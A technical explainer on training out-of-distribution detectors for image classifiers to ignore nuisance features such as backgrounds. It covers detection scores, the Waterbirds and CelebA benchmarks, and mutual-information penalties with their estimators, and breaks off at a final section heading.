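# Training out-of-distribution detectors to ignore nuisance features

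## What the detector scores and what counts as a nuisance

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a trained model is of a kind absent from the training data. A classifier on its own assigns every input to one of the classes in its training set. A detector adds a score for how unfamiliar the input is, and inputs that score above a threshold go to a person for review. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set out the task for neural networks and showed how to test it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with naming the task. Detectors often respond to properties that have no bearing on what an input is, such as the background of a photograph or the scale of a signal. One remedy is to train the network so that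 its features carry as little information as possible about such properties.

Suppose a classifier sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and was trained on pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The detector should flag a photograph of a boat on a lake, because a boat is neither kind of bird. But the lake resembles the water in the training set, so if the score depends mostly on the water, the detector misses the novelty and accepts the boat as a waterbird. In a photograph of a duck in a living room, the class is familiar and only the background is new, so a detector that reacts to backgrounds raises a false alarm. Both errors occur because the score depends on the background.

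The boat example comes from *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021), which uses it to illustrate how a classifier that relies on the water can give a confident answer about an object it has no class for. More generally, let x be the input, y its label and z a nuisance, meaning a property of the input that should not affect the decision. A semantic shift is a change in y to a value that never occurred in training. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) calls an input a shared-nuisance OOD input when its label is new but its nuisance value occurred in training, as with the boat on water. A cat indoors doesn't qualify because both the animal and the setting are new to the bird classifier, so a detector can correctly flag the image based on the setting alone.

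### Two families of score

A classifier works in stages. Its layers turn x into a vector of features, the representation r(x), usually the values at the last layer before the output. The output layer turns r(x) into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j}e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

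Output-based detection computes a novelty score from the logits or the probabilities, while feature-based detection computes it from the distance between r(x) and the training data. The three formulas below are signed so that a higher score means a more novel input.

The oldest of them is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability,

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=-\max_k\,p(y=k\mid x),$$

which measures how decisively the classifier prefers its top class to the rest. Taken at face value the probability misleads. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. The ranking held up better than the number did: a random genuine digit still got a higher top probability than a random noise image about nine times in ten.

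Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead. With its temperature parameter set to one, it is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The energy score measures the total evidence for all the known classes and keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. Suppose a two-class network gives the logits 8 and 0 for one input and 3 and −5 for another. The softmax probabilities are identical because the logits differ by 8 in both cases, but the energies are about −8 and −3, so the second input scores as more novel. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of everyday objects gave a familiar image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also showed that the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest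 logit. For familiar inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score.

New detectors still build on the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each logit's average on ID data before computing the score, because some classes receive larger logits regardless of the image.

Among feature-based scores the standard one is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought to this task:

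$$s_{\text{MD}}(x)=\min_k\,\big(r(x)-\mu_k\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(r(x)-\mu_k\big).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average representation of the training examples of class k, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score measures the squared distance from r(x) to the nearest class centre, relative to how much the training data vary in each direction, so a small displacement adds a lot to the distance in directions where the training data vary little. Lee and colleagues preferred features to outputs because an input can be far from all the training data and still be well to one side of the boundary between two classes, where the softmax probability is high.

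They tested the idea on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with house numbers as the OOD inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain distance detected 55%. The method's best-known result, 96%, also required slightly perturbing each test image and combining distances from every layer, using weights they fitted on validation samples. Later work on nuisances mostly uses the plain version on the last layer, so its results are not comparable to the 96%.

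None of the three formulas contains z, so any background information left in the logits or in r(x) contributes to the score just as information about the bird does.

### Two measures of success

Researchers compare detectors by two metrics, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random ID input. A perfect detector reaches 100% and random guessing 50%; below 50%, the detector usually scores the ID input as more novel. AUROC needs no threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it stays the same if the sign of the score and the choice of positive group are both reversed. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

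Whether one detector beats another depends somewhat on whether they are compared by FPR@95 or AUROC. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with energy and cut FPR@95 from 51% to 33%, averaged over six OOD collections, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six, a collection of texture photographs, FPR@95 improved from 59% to 53% but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

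Neither number reflects how rare novel inputs are in use. If ten in ten thousand inputs are novel, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar ones produces about 500 false alarms and catches at most ten novel inputs.

### Mutual information and independence

The bird example corresponds to a real test set, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining bird photographs from one collection with land and water backgrounds from another, to control how often bird and background match. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of training images for each combination. The numbers in brackets in the table are the counts expected if bird type and background were unrelated and the row and column totals stayed the same.

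| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (2,729) | 184 (953) | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 (825) | 1,057 (288) | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

About 95% of each sort of bird appears on its usual background. Mutual information puts one number on this dependence:

$$I(y;z)=\sum_{y,z}p(y,z)\,\log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}.$$

The fraction is the ratio of how often a combination occurs to how often it would occur if the two variables were independent, and the sum averages the logarithm of this ratio over the data. The result measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base two. In the table, the uncertainty about the background of a random training image is 0.82 bits, and learning the bird type reduces it by 0.54 bits.

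For a detector, the more important quantity is $I(r(x);z)$, the information that the representation carries about the nuisance, and the training methods penalise it. Two independence requirements are easy to confuse. Marginal independence, written $r(x)\perp z$, means that the representation carries no information about the background over the whole data set. Conditional independence, $r(x)\perp z\mid y$, means that it carries no information about the background once the bird type is known, so $r(x)$ could not be used to tell the backgrounds apart among waterbirds alone or among landbirds alone.

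Conditional independence given the class and marginal independence over the whole table do not imply each other. A representation that records the bird type perfectly and nothing else is constant within each class, so it is conditionally independent of the background. Over the whole table, it still carries 0.54 bits of information about the background, because waterbirds are mostly on water. For the other direction, suppose a table has equal numbers in all four cells and a representation records only whether bird and background match. Half the water pictures match and so do half the land pictures, so the representation alone carries no information about the background. But if we also know that the bird is a waterbird, a match means the background is water.

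Zhang and Ranganath use a continuous version of the match-recording case to show how it bears on detection. In their version, y and z are both uniform between 0 and 1, and the representation is their sum, minus 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. This representation is marginally independent of z. They then add a new kind of input whose y lies between −1 and 0 and whose z takes the same values as before. Its representations spread from −1 to 1, and half of them fall in the same range as those of the familiar inputs, where no detector can separate the two groups with certainty. A representation equal to y alone would separate them completely. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that a useful representation has to satisfy both conditions.

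### Who decides what the nuisance is

So far, we have assumed that someone has specified which variable is z. The formula for mutual information can't determine this because it is symmetric. Swapping the words "bird" and "background" in the table would leave every number unchanged.

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, give the example of two companies that both want to detect anomalies in images of cars. One looks for new car models and wants the representation to ignore how the car is driven, while the other looks for unusual driving and wants it to ignore the car model. If both used the same detector on the same images, each would count the other's discoveries as false alarms. They argue that the right representation can't be identified from the images alone, because nothing in the data shows which features a company wants to ignore.

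Classifiers have labels, which unsupervised detectors lack, but the labels only partly specify which features are nuisances. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background agrees with the label on 95% of the training images, and only 240 of the 4,795 images contradict it. Labels also cover only the known classes. They distinguish a heron from a sparrow, but they don't determine whether a heron in a living room should count as new. That depends on what the detector is for. As Zhang and Ranganath observe, a factory inspecting its products wants to detect defects, not intact products in a new setting, but a company investigating where its goods end up might want the reverse.

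People can guide the training by labeling only the attribute to be ignored, a method Reiss and colleagues mention. Zhang and Ranganath also tried using the outer border of each image as a stand-in for the background. This requires no background labels, but someone must decide that the object sits in the middle. In both cases, the choice of what to ignore comes from a person rather than from the data, and if that choice is wrong, the training removes the wrong information.

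### The recurring test sets

Most of this research uses two other test sets besides Waterbirds. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which Sagawa and colleagues took hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the nuisance. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, compared with 22,880 that show blond women, while the dark-haired portraits are split fairly evenly between men and women. The mutual information between hair colour and gender is therefore only about 0.08 bits, far less than between bird and background. But mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when the dependence is severe in a rare group. The nuisance still did harm when Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training (ERM, which minimises the average error), with accuracy of 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

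Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in artificial colours. In the original version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the label indicates whether the digit is below five, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped. The colour, red or green, agrees with the label more often than the digit does, so a classifier can reduce its training error by using the colour.

These sets were made for classification. To test detection, researchers add images of new classes with familiar nuisance values, and they have not all done so in the same way:

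| Test set | Zhang and Ranganath: label; nuisance | Their shared-nuisance OOD inputs | Ming and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird; water or land | Land and water scenes without birds | The same design |
| CelebA | Blond or not; male or female | People without hair | Grey hair or not; bald men as OOD inputs |
| Coloured MNIST | Binary label that agrees with the digit, 0 or 1, 75% of the time; red or green digit | The other digits | Digit 0 or 1; background in one of four colours |

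Scores from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable, especially on MNIST, where one version has flipped labels, so even perfect digit recognition predicts the label only 75% of the time. The original Waterbirds dataset mislabels three landbird species, including the Western Meadowlark, as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which still uses all three datasets together, corrects these labels.

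The Waterbirds detection test also differs from the boat example. Its OOD images are mostly empty scenery, so the detector has to notice that the bird is missing, which may be easier or harder than noticing a boat. The test has no equivalent of the duck in the living room, because its familiar birds have the same two kinds of background as the birds in training. A detector that flagged every bird indoors as OOD would therefore score no worse on AUROC or FPR@95.

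## How nuisance features mislead detectors

Ming and colleagues measured how detection changes as a nuisance becomes a better predictor of the label. They treat an input as $x=\tau(v,z)$, where the function τ turns two sorts of feature into pixels. The invariant features v, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws, make it a waterbird or a landbird. The environmental features z are the nuisance. Ming and colleagues compared shared-nuisance OOD inputs with fully new ones, in which both v and z are new, like the cat indoors.

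### What a stronger correlation does

They trained a ResNet-18, a common, modestly sized image classifier, on versions of Waterbirds that differed in ρ, the share of each bird type that appears on its usual background. At ρ = 0.5, the background gives no information about the bird. The shared-nuisance inputs were land and water scenes, and the fully new inputs came from one set of house numbers and two sets of scene photographs. The table gives energy score results averaged over four training runs and, for the fully new inputs, over the three sets.

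| ρ | Shared-nuisance: FPR@95 | Shared-nuisance: AUROC | Fully new: FPR@95 | Fully new: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 88.5% | 19.2% | 92.8% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 81.0% | 37.4% | 92.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 79.8% | 51.3% | 86.8% |

Detection gets worse for both groups as the correlation grows. But the correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the detector accepts 60% of the empty scenery even at ρ = 0.5, where the background is useless for classification. The Waterbirds results are also noisy, with a standard deviation in shared-nuisance FPR@95 of about 12 points at each ρ, nearly as large as the rise from 60% to 74%.

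Coloured MNIST gives clearer evidence. In Ming and colleagues' version, each digit has two usual background colours out of four. As the share of digits on their usual colours rose from 50% to 70% and then 90%, FPR@95 for digits of other classes rose from 5% to 14% and then 30%. Classification accuracy on ID data stayed at or above 99.97% throughout, so it did not reflect the decline in detection. On CelebA the correlation mattered less. When about 80% of grey-haired people in training were male, the detector accepted 71% of bald men as ID. When Ming and colleagues reduced the male share to 70%, it accepted 70% of them.

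The gap between shared-nuisance and fully new inputs may not be due to nuisances alone. A house number differs from a bird photograph in subject, texture and resolution as well as background, and any of these differences could make it easier to detect. Comparing different values of ρ avoids this problem because the OOD images stay the same while the training data change.

Ming and colleagues also checked how the network classified the shared-nuisance images. It classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds, 81% of the land scenes as landbirds, and 87% of the bald men as grey-haired. The predictions follow the nuisance closely, as expected from a classifier that uses it.

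### Which scores it affects

The same experiments compared five detectors: the three scores from the previous section, ODIN, and a score based on Gram matrices. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before taking the highest softmax probability. The Gram matrix score checks whether pairs of features vary together as they did in training. The table shows FPR@95, with ρ at 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA.

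| Detector | Waterbirds, shared-nuisance | Waterbirds, fully new | CelebA, shared-nuisance | CelebA, fully new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% | 81.1% | 11.5% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Gram matrices | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

The two feature-based scores detect nearly all fully new inputs, but on shared-nuisance inputs their advantage is small or absent except on Coloured MNIST. There, FPR@95 is 43% with the softmax score, 15% with the distance and 4% with Gram matrices. On CelebA, energy does better than both feature-based scores.

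Zhang and Ranganath repeated the comparison and found feature-based detection less effective. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis distance sometimes did worse than output-based scores even when the correlation was strong. One reason is that they used only the last layer before the output, whereas Ming and colleagues combined distances from all layers. Another is the random seed used to generate Waterbirds. Baseline results varied drastically across the seeds Zhang and Ranganath tried, so a single result on this test set is weak evidence of how often a detector would fail elsewhere.

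Both groups found that shared-nuisance inputs are generally harder to detect and that output-based scores get worse as ρ rises. Zhang and Ranganath found that the distance score performs poorly but stays fairly stable as ρ changes. They explain the two patterns separately.

### Why output scores fail

If the logits depend almost entirely on the background $z$, so that $f(x)\approx g(z)$, a boat on a lake gets about the same logits as a duck on a lake. No output-based score can then separate the two images, so replacing the softmax score with energy doesn't help. The detector may still catch a cat indoors, because an unfamiliar background can produce unusual logits.

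A classifier that also uses the bird can make the same mistake. Suppose that, in a two-class network, the bird contributes 4 to the difference between the logits and the background contributes 3:

- A duck on water gets 4 + 3 = 7, which gives a top probability of 99.9%.
- A boat on water gets only the 3 from the background, which still gives 95%.
- A duck on land gets 4 − 3 = 1, which gives 73%.

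The detector would flag the duck on land before it flagged the boat. This reversal happens whenever the background contributes more than half as much as the bird. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a toy data set, where a biased decision boundary gives a new input high confidence and an unusual member of a known class low confidence.

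One might hope to prevent this by training on several environments, meaning groups of data collected under different settings, and keeping only features that predict the label equally well in all of them. Ming and colleagues proved that a classifier can pass this test and still use the nuisance. Their model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and both v and z follow normal distributions whose means change sign with the label. The distribution of v is the same everywhere. The mean of z is $y\mu_e$ and its variance $\sigma_e^2$, and both $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment e. If there are no more environments than nuisance features, and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, then there is a unit vector u such that

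$$\frac{u^{\top}\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}=\beta>0\quad\text{for every environment } e.$$

So the weighted sum $u^{\top}z$ should get the same weight in every environment, just as a genuine feature of the bird would. Suppose there are two environments and two background features, each with variance 1. In one environment, the first feature averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, while the second feature is uninformative. In the other environment, the features swap roles. Neither feature predicts the label in both environments, but their sum predicts it equally well in both. The sum therefore meets the criterion of a method that looks for stable predictors, and using it lowers the classification error.

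Now consider an OOD input whose own features favour neither class. If the two classes are equally common, its probability of belonging to class 1 is

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta u^{\top}z}}.$$

In the example, an average background for class 1 makes the probability 98%, although the object belongs to neither class. A more extreme background can push it arbitrarily close to 100%. If the representation contained only v, the probability for the same input would be 50%.

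The proof shows that such classifiers and inputs exist. It doesn't show that training produces these classifiers or how common the inputs are among real photographs. It also doesn't explain why distances fail, because it concerns output confidence.

To check the theory, Ming and colleagues trained networks with five methods meant to make predictors hold up across environments. On Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, FPR@95 for shared-nuisance inputs was between 71% and 74% for all five, compared with 74% for ordinary training, and the standard deviations were 11 to 15 points. They took the lack of improvement as agreement with the theory. Zhang and Ranganath suggest another explanation, that the environments were defined by background alone. Every picture in one environment had water and every picture in the other had land, so for several of the methods, doing well in one did not constrain the network's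 behavior in the other. The experiment therefore can't separate the difficulty in the theorem from a poor choice of environments. Zhang and Ranganath's own remedy, which first reweights the data to break the link between label and background, did improve output-based detection.

### Why distance scores fail

Zhang and Ranganath argue that the problem with the Mahalanobis distance is background information in r(x) itself. The distance doesn't depend on which class the network prefers, so a misleading background can't affect it by making a prediction confident. If the representation had no background information, a boat on water should be as easy to detect as a boat in an unfamiliar setting. When many features encode the background, the boat on water resembles the training data along all of them and differs only along the few that describe the object.

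Decision trees trained to predict the background from the features of ordinarily trained Waterbirds networks reached an AUROC of 92% at ρ = 0.7 and 93% at ρ = 0.9. The features thus reveal the background about equally well at both values of ρ, which fits with the distance score changing little with ρ. A likely reason is that the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and could represent scenery before they saw any Waterbirds images.

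The two families of score differ similarly on images of house numbers. As ρ rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability on these images fell from 97.0% to 91.5%, while the AUROC of the last-layer distance stayed at 98% to 99%. The images contain neither the birds nor the scenery, so nuisance features in r(x) can even help the distance score detect them.

Zhang and Ranganath attribute the failure to estimation error, and argue that nuisance features make the detector more vulnerable to it. If r(x) contains everything needed to tell new inputs from familiar ones, a detector with a perfect model of the training density would find the boat no matter how many background features r(x) also contained. The Mahalanobis score has only an approximate model, which treats each class as a normal distribution. If the boat differs from the birds along a single direction, the model must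 be accurate in that direction, which nobody knows in advance. An error in one direction matters less when the boat differs along many.

When new and familiar inputs overlap in feature space, extra background features harm detection even if the density model is exact. Suppose the feature vector r(x) has 10 independent features, each normal with variance 1, and a new class shifts one of them by 4. The squared distance from the training mean averages 10 for familiar inputs and 26 for new ones, and AUROC is about 95%. Now add 502 background features in which the new inputs look ordinary, for a total of 512, the number in the last layer of a ResNet-18. The averages become 512 and 528, still 16 apart, but the standard deviation for familiar inputs grows from 4.5 to 32, and AUROC falls to about 64%. The density model is exact in both cases, but the added features contribute random variation to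 every distance, and the detector has no information about which feature distinguishes the new class.

### Known classes under changed conditions

A detector can also make the opposite error and raise a false alarm on a familiar class, as with the duck in the living room or a blurred photograph of a dog. Researchers call it a covariate shift when the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposed a test in which the detector must accept shifted images of known classes and still reject new classes. Detectors with nearly perfect results on older tests did much worse on this one.

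The paper also introduced a score that detects covariate shift by measuring only low-level image statistics. On the older benchmark based on MNIST digits, this score beat all the earlier detectors and was nearly perfect, even though it was designed to detect changes in appearance, not new classes. The new classes in that benchmark came from datasets that also looked different, so a detector could succeed by reacting to nuisance features. This may also partly explain the near-perfect results of feature-based scores on fully new inputs.

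*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) ran the full-spectrum test on a larger scale, with classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To the usual test images it added images with corruptions such as blur, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs, all of which count as ID. The new classes are split into a near group, which is hard to tell from ImageNet, and a far group, which is easier to tell apart. The table compares AUROC before and after adding the shifted images. GradNorm is a score based on the size of a gradient in the network, and SHE compares features with stored patterns from the training data.

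| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most detectors lost more than ten points on the near group. MOS, which first sorts the classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

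These averages understate the problem because they include the ordinary ImageNet images. The test has 45,000 ordinary images and 10,000 corrupted ones, and the published sizes of the style and newly collected sets are 30,000 and 10,000, so slightly more than half of the ID images are shifted. AUROC over a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs over its parts. For maximum softmax probability on the near group, the AUROC on shifted images alone is therefore about 47%, slightly below chance.

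Varying the appearance of training images helps somewhat. With AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly distorted copies of each image, SHE improved from 61.2% to 69.7% on the near group in the full-spectrum test but stayed at 83% on the far group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images encourage a network to rely on features of the object. They also tested DINOv2, a model trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. A simple classifier on its features beat an ImageNet classifier of the same architecture in every detection comparison, including the full-spectrum ones. But DINOv2's training data may have included some of the supposedly new classes and styles, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that its features ignore nuisances.

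Researchers disagree about whether rejecting a shifted image is an error. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is, because a person would still recognise what the image shows and because a classifier's ability to handle shifted images is wasted if it refuses them. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that all the detectors it tested respond to image corruption, and it distinguishes two goals. New-class detection should accept every shifted image of a known class, whereas failure detection should accept only those the classifier gets right, since refusing an image that it would have misclassified prevents a mistake.

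The choice of goal greatly affects the OpenOOD results. The classifier's accuracy falls from 76% on ordinary ImageNet images to 54% on the combined set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. If the goal is to find new classes, a detector that rejected every shifted image would always be wrong, but if the goal is to prevent misclassification, it would be right about two-thirds of the time.

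## The mutual-information penalty and how it is estimated

Since background information in r(x) misleads distance scores, the direct remedy is to add a term to the training loss that grows with this information. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, give the objective in a general form:

$$\min\;\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,I\big(z;r(x)\big).$$

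The first term is the classification loss, and the second is the mutual information between the nuisance z and the representation r(x), weighted by the constant λ. Ideally r(x) would be independent of z, but requiring strict independence makes optimisation hard, so Moyer and colleagues penalise dependence instead. If both terms are in nats and λ = 1, a feature that adds one nat of information about the background lowers the total only if it cuts the classification loss by more than one nat. Training requires a nuisance value for every image, but the trained network takes only x as input.

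### One training step

Computing the penalty exactly would require the distribution of r(x) for each background, and this distribution shifts whenever the encoder, the part of the network that computes r(x), changes. Most methods therefore train an auxiliary model, the critic, alongside the encoder. On Waterbirds, one step goes like this:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and train the critic to predict land or water from r(x). Zhang and Ranganath use a small network with two hidden layers and train it for two passes through the data.
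2. Estimate the information by averaging $\log\,[q(z\mid r(x))/p(z)]$, where q is the probability that the critic gives to the true background. Suppose the two backgrounds are equally common, and the critic gives the true one 90% for nine images in ten and 10% for the rest. The nine contribute 0.85 bits each and the tenth −2.32 bits, so the average is 0.53 bits.
3. Hold the critic fixed and adjust the encoder and classifier slightly, in the direction that lowers the classification loss plus λ times the estimate. The gradient runs back through the critic into the features, which shift so that the critic predicts the background less well.

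The features have now changed, so the critic is out of date and the cycle starts again. This makes training take a lot of computation. Zhang and Ranganath's CelebA training set has 5,548 portraits. If each step used 100 of them, the encoder would take 56 steps to go through the set once, and the critic would go through it 112 times in that period. Their training runs lasted from several minutes to several days. Detection afterwards takes the same amount of computation as with any other classifier.

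### The contrast with the information bottleneck

An older idea, the information bottleneck, limits everything that the representation retains about the input:

$$\max\; I\big(r(x);y\big)-\beta\,I\big(r(x);x\big).$$

The nuisance z doesn't appear, so nobody has to label it. Compression of this kind does remove a nuisance that is independent of the label. In that case, information about y and information about z both take up room in r(x), and the chain rule for mutual information gives

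$$I\big(r(x);z\big)\le I\big(r(x);x\big)-I\big(r(x);y\big).$$

If training keeps the label information and removes the rest, the right-hand side shrinks, and so does the nuisance information. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) confirmed this effect on handwritten digits partly covered by random clutter. As the network stored less information in its weights, its features carried less information about the clutter but just as much about the digit.

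In Waterbirds the background predicts the label, so the inequality no longer applies. A bottleneck is trained to keep information that predicts the label, so compression creates no particular pressure to drop the background. *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that a method without nuisance labels can't remove a predictive but unwanted feature, because nothing identifies the feature as unwanted. It also reports that the bottleneck is hard to optimise in practice.

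Detection methods still use the bottleneck. *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi, 2025) derives a function that reshapes a trained network's features before scoring. The loss rewards a large difference between the ID and OOD distributions of the reshaped feature and includes a bottleneck that compresses the feature while keeping information about whether an input is OOD. Deriving the function requires an assumption about what OOD features look like, and the loss has no variable for the background or any other named nuisance.

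### Estimates from a critic

The average in step 2 is the simplest estimator. It rests on the inequality

$$I\big(z;r(x)\big)\;\ge\;H(z)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid r(x))\big],$$

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the nuisance before anyone looks at r(x). The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the critic's probabilities and the correct ones. It closes only if the critic models the distribution of z given r(x) perfectly, as *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) notes. For a nuisance with a few discrete values, the critic is just a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, and *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) uses one in this way.

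Predicting z is impractical when z is itself an image, such as the outer border that stands in for the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the density-ratio method instead. They form true pairs, in which r(x) and z come from the same image, and shuffled pairs, in which z comes from another image picked at random. The critic learns to tell them apart. If c(r, z) is its probability that a pair is true, and the two sorts of pair are equally common, the estimate is the average log odds over true pairs:

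$$\hat I=\mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\left[\log\frac{c(r(x),z)}{1-c(r(x),z)}\right].$$

Suppose there are two equally common backgrounds and r(x) reveals which one an image has. All true pairs match and half of the shuffled pairs do, so a matching pair is twice as likely to be true as shuffled. A perfect critic gives it a probability of 2/3, the odds are 2, and the estimate is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is correct. An imperfect critic can err in either direction here, because nothing forces its odds to form a proper density ratio. A correction restores the lower bound: with T for the log odds, or for any other function of the pair,

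$$I\big(z;r(x)\big)\ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[T]-\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

The estimator MINE trains a network to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

Gradient reversal is a cheaper way to train against a critic. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, use a critic that predicts z, which they call an adversary, and insert a layer $g_\lambda$ between it and the encoder:

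$$\min\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(\text{adv}(g_\lambda(r(x))),z\big).$$

The layer leaves r(x) unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, so a single update makes the adversary better at predicting z and the features less useful for predicting it. Moyer and colleagues show that the ideal version of this game also minimises I(z; r(x)), because the lowest loss any adversary could reach equals the uncertainty about z that remains given r(x). This equivalence holds only if the adversary reaches that minimum at every step, which it may never do when the encoder is updated at the same time.

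### Kernels and upper bounds

Kernel methods dispense with the critic. A kernel k(r, r′) is a fixed measure of similarity between two representations, for example one that decays with the squared distance between them. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares images on land, with representations r and r′, to images on water, with representations s and s′:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(r,r')+\mathbb{E}\,k(s,s')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,s).$$

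The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between images on two backgrounds is positive if images on the same background resemble each other more than images on different ones. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only when the two distributions of images are identical. PCIR, a detection method that needs fewer labels, uses MMD.

For nuisances with many values there is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With a second kernel h for the nuisance, and N images with $k_{ij}=k(r_i,r_j)$ and $h_{ij}=h(z_i,z_j)$, the estimate is

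$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}h_{ij}+\frac{1}{N^4}\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}\sum_{l,m}h_{lm}-\frac{2}{N^3}\sum_{i,j,l}k_{ij}h_{il}.$$

This measures whether pairs of images with similar representations also tend to have similar nuisance values. Neither quantity is in bits, so a λ tuned for mutual information has to be retuned. Both also require enough images of each kind in a batch. A random batch of 128 images from the Waterbirds training set contains only one or two waterbirds on land, too few to compare backgrounds among waterbirds.

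All the critic bounds lie below the true information, and a penalty would ideally use a bound from above. Moyer and colleagues derive one for encoders that add random noise to their output. Because the encoder computes r from x alone,

$$I(z;r)\le I(r;x)-H(x\mid z)-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid r,z)\big].$$

H(x | z) is fixed by the data, so training minimises only two terms, the total information in r and the error of a decoder p that reconstructs the image from r and z. Because the decoder already receives the background as an input, storing it in r as well increases the first term without reducing the second, and training tends to remove it from r. The method requires a second network that generates images. It also can't give an absolute value for the information about the background that remains in r, because H(x | z) is unknown.

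Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, avoid the decoder by comparing true and shuffled pairs:

$$I(z;r)\le \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[\log p(z\mid r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log p(z\mid r)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It requires the true conditional distribution p(z | r), which is unknown for a learned representation, so in practice a critic q replaces it. Cheng and colleagues point out that the result may then no longer be an upper bound, though it still is if the critic's joint distribution of r and z is closer to the true one than to the distribution of shuffled pairs.

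### Why a low estimate can mislead

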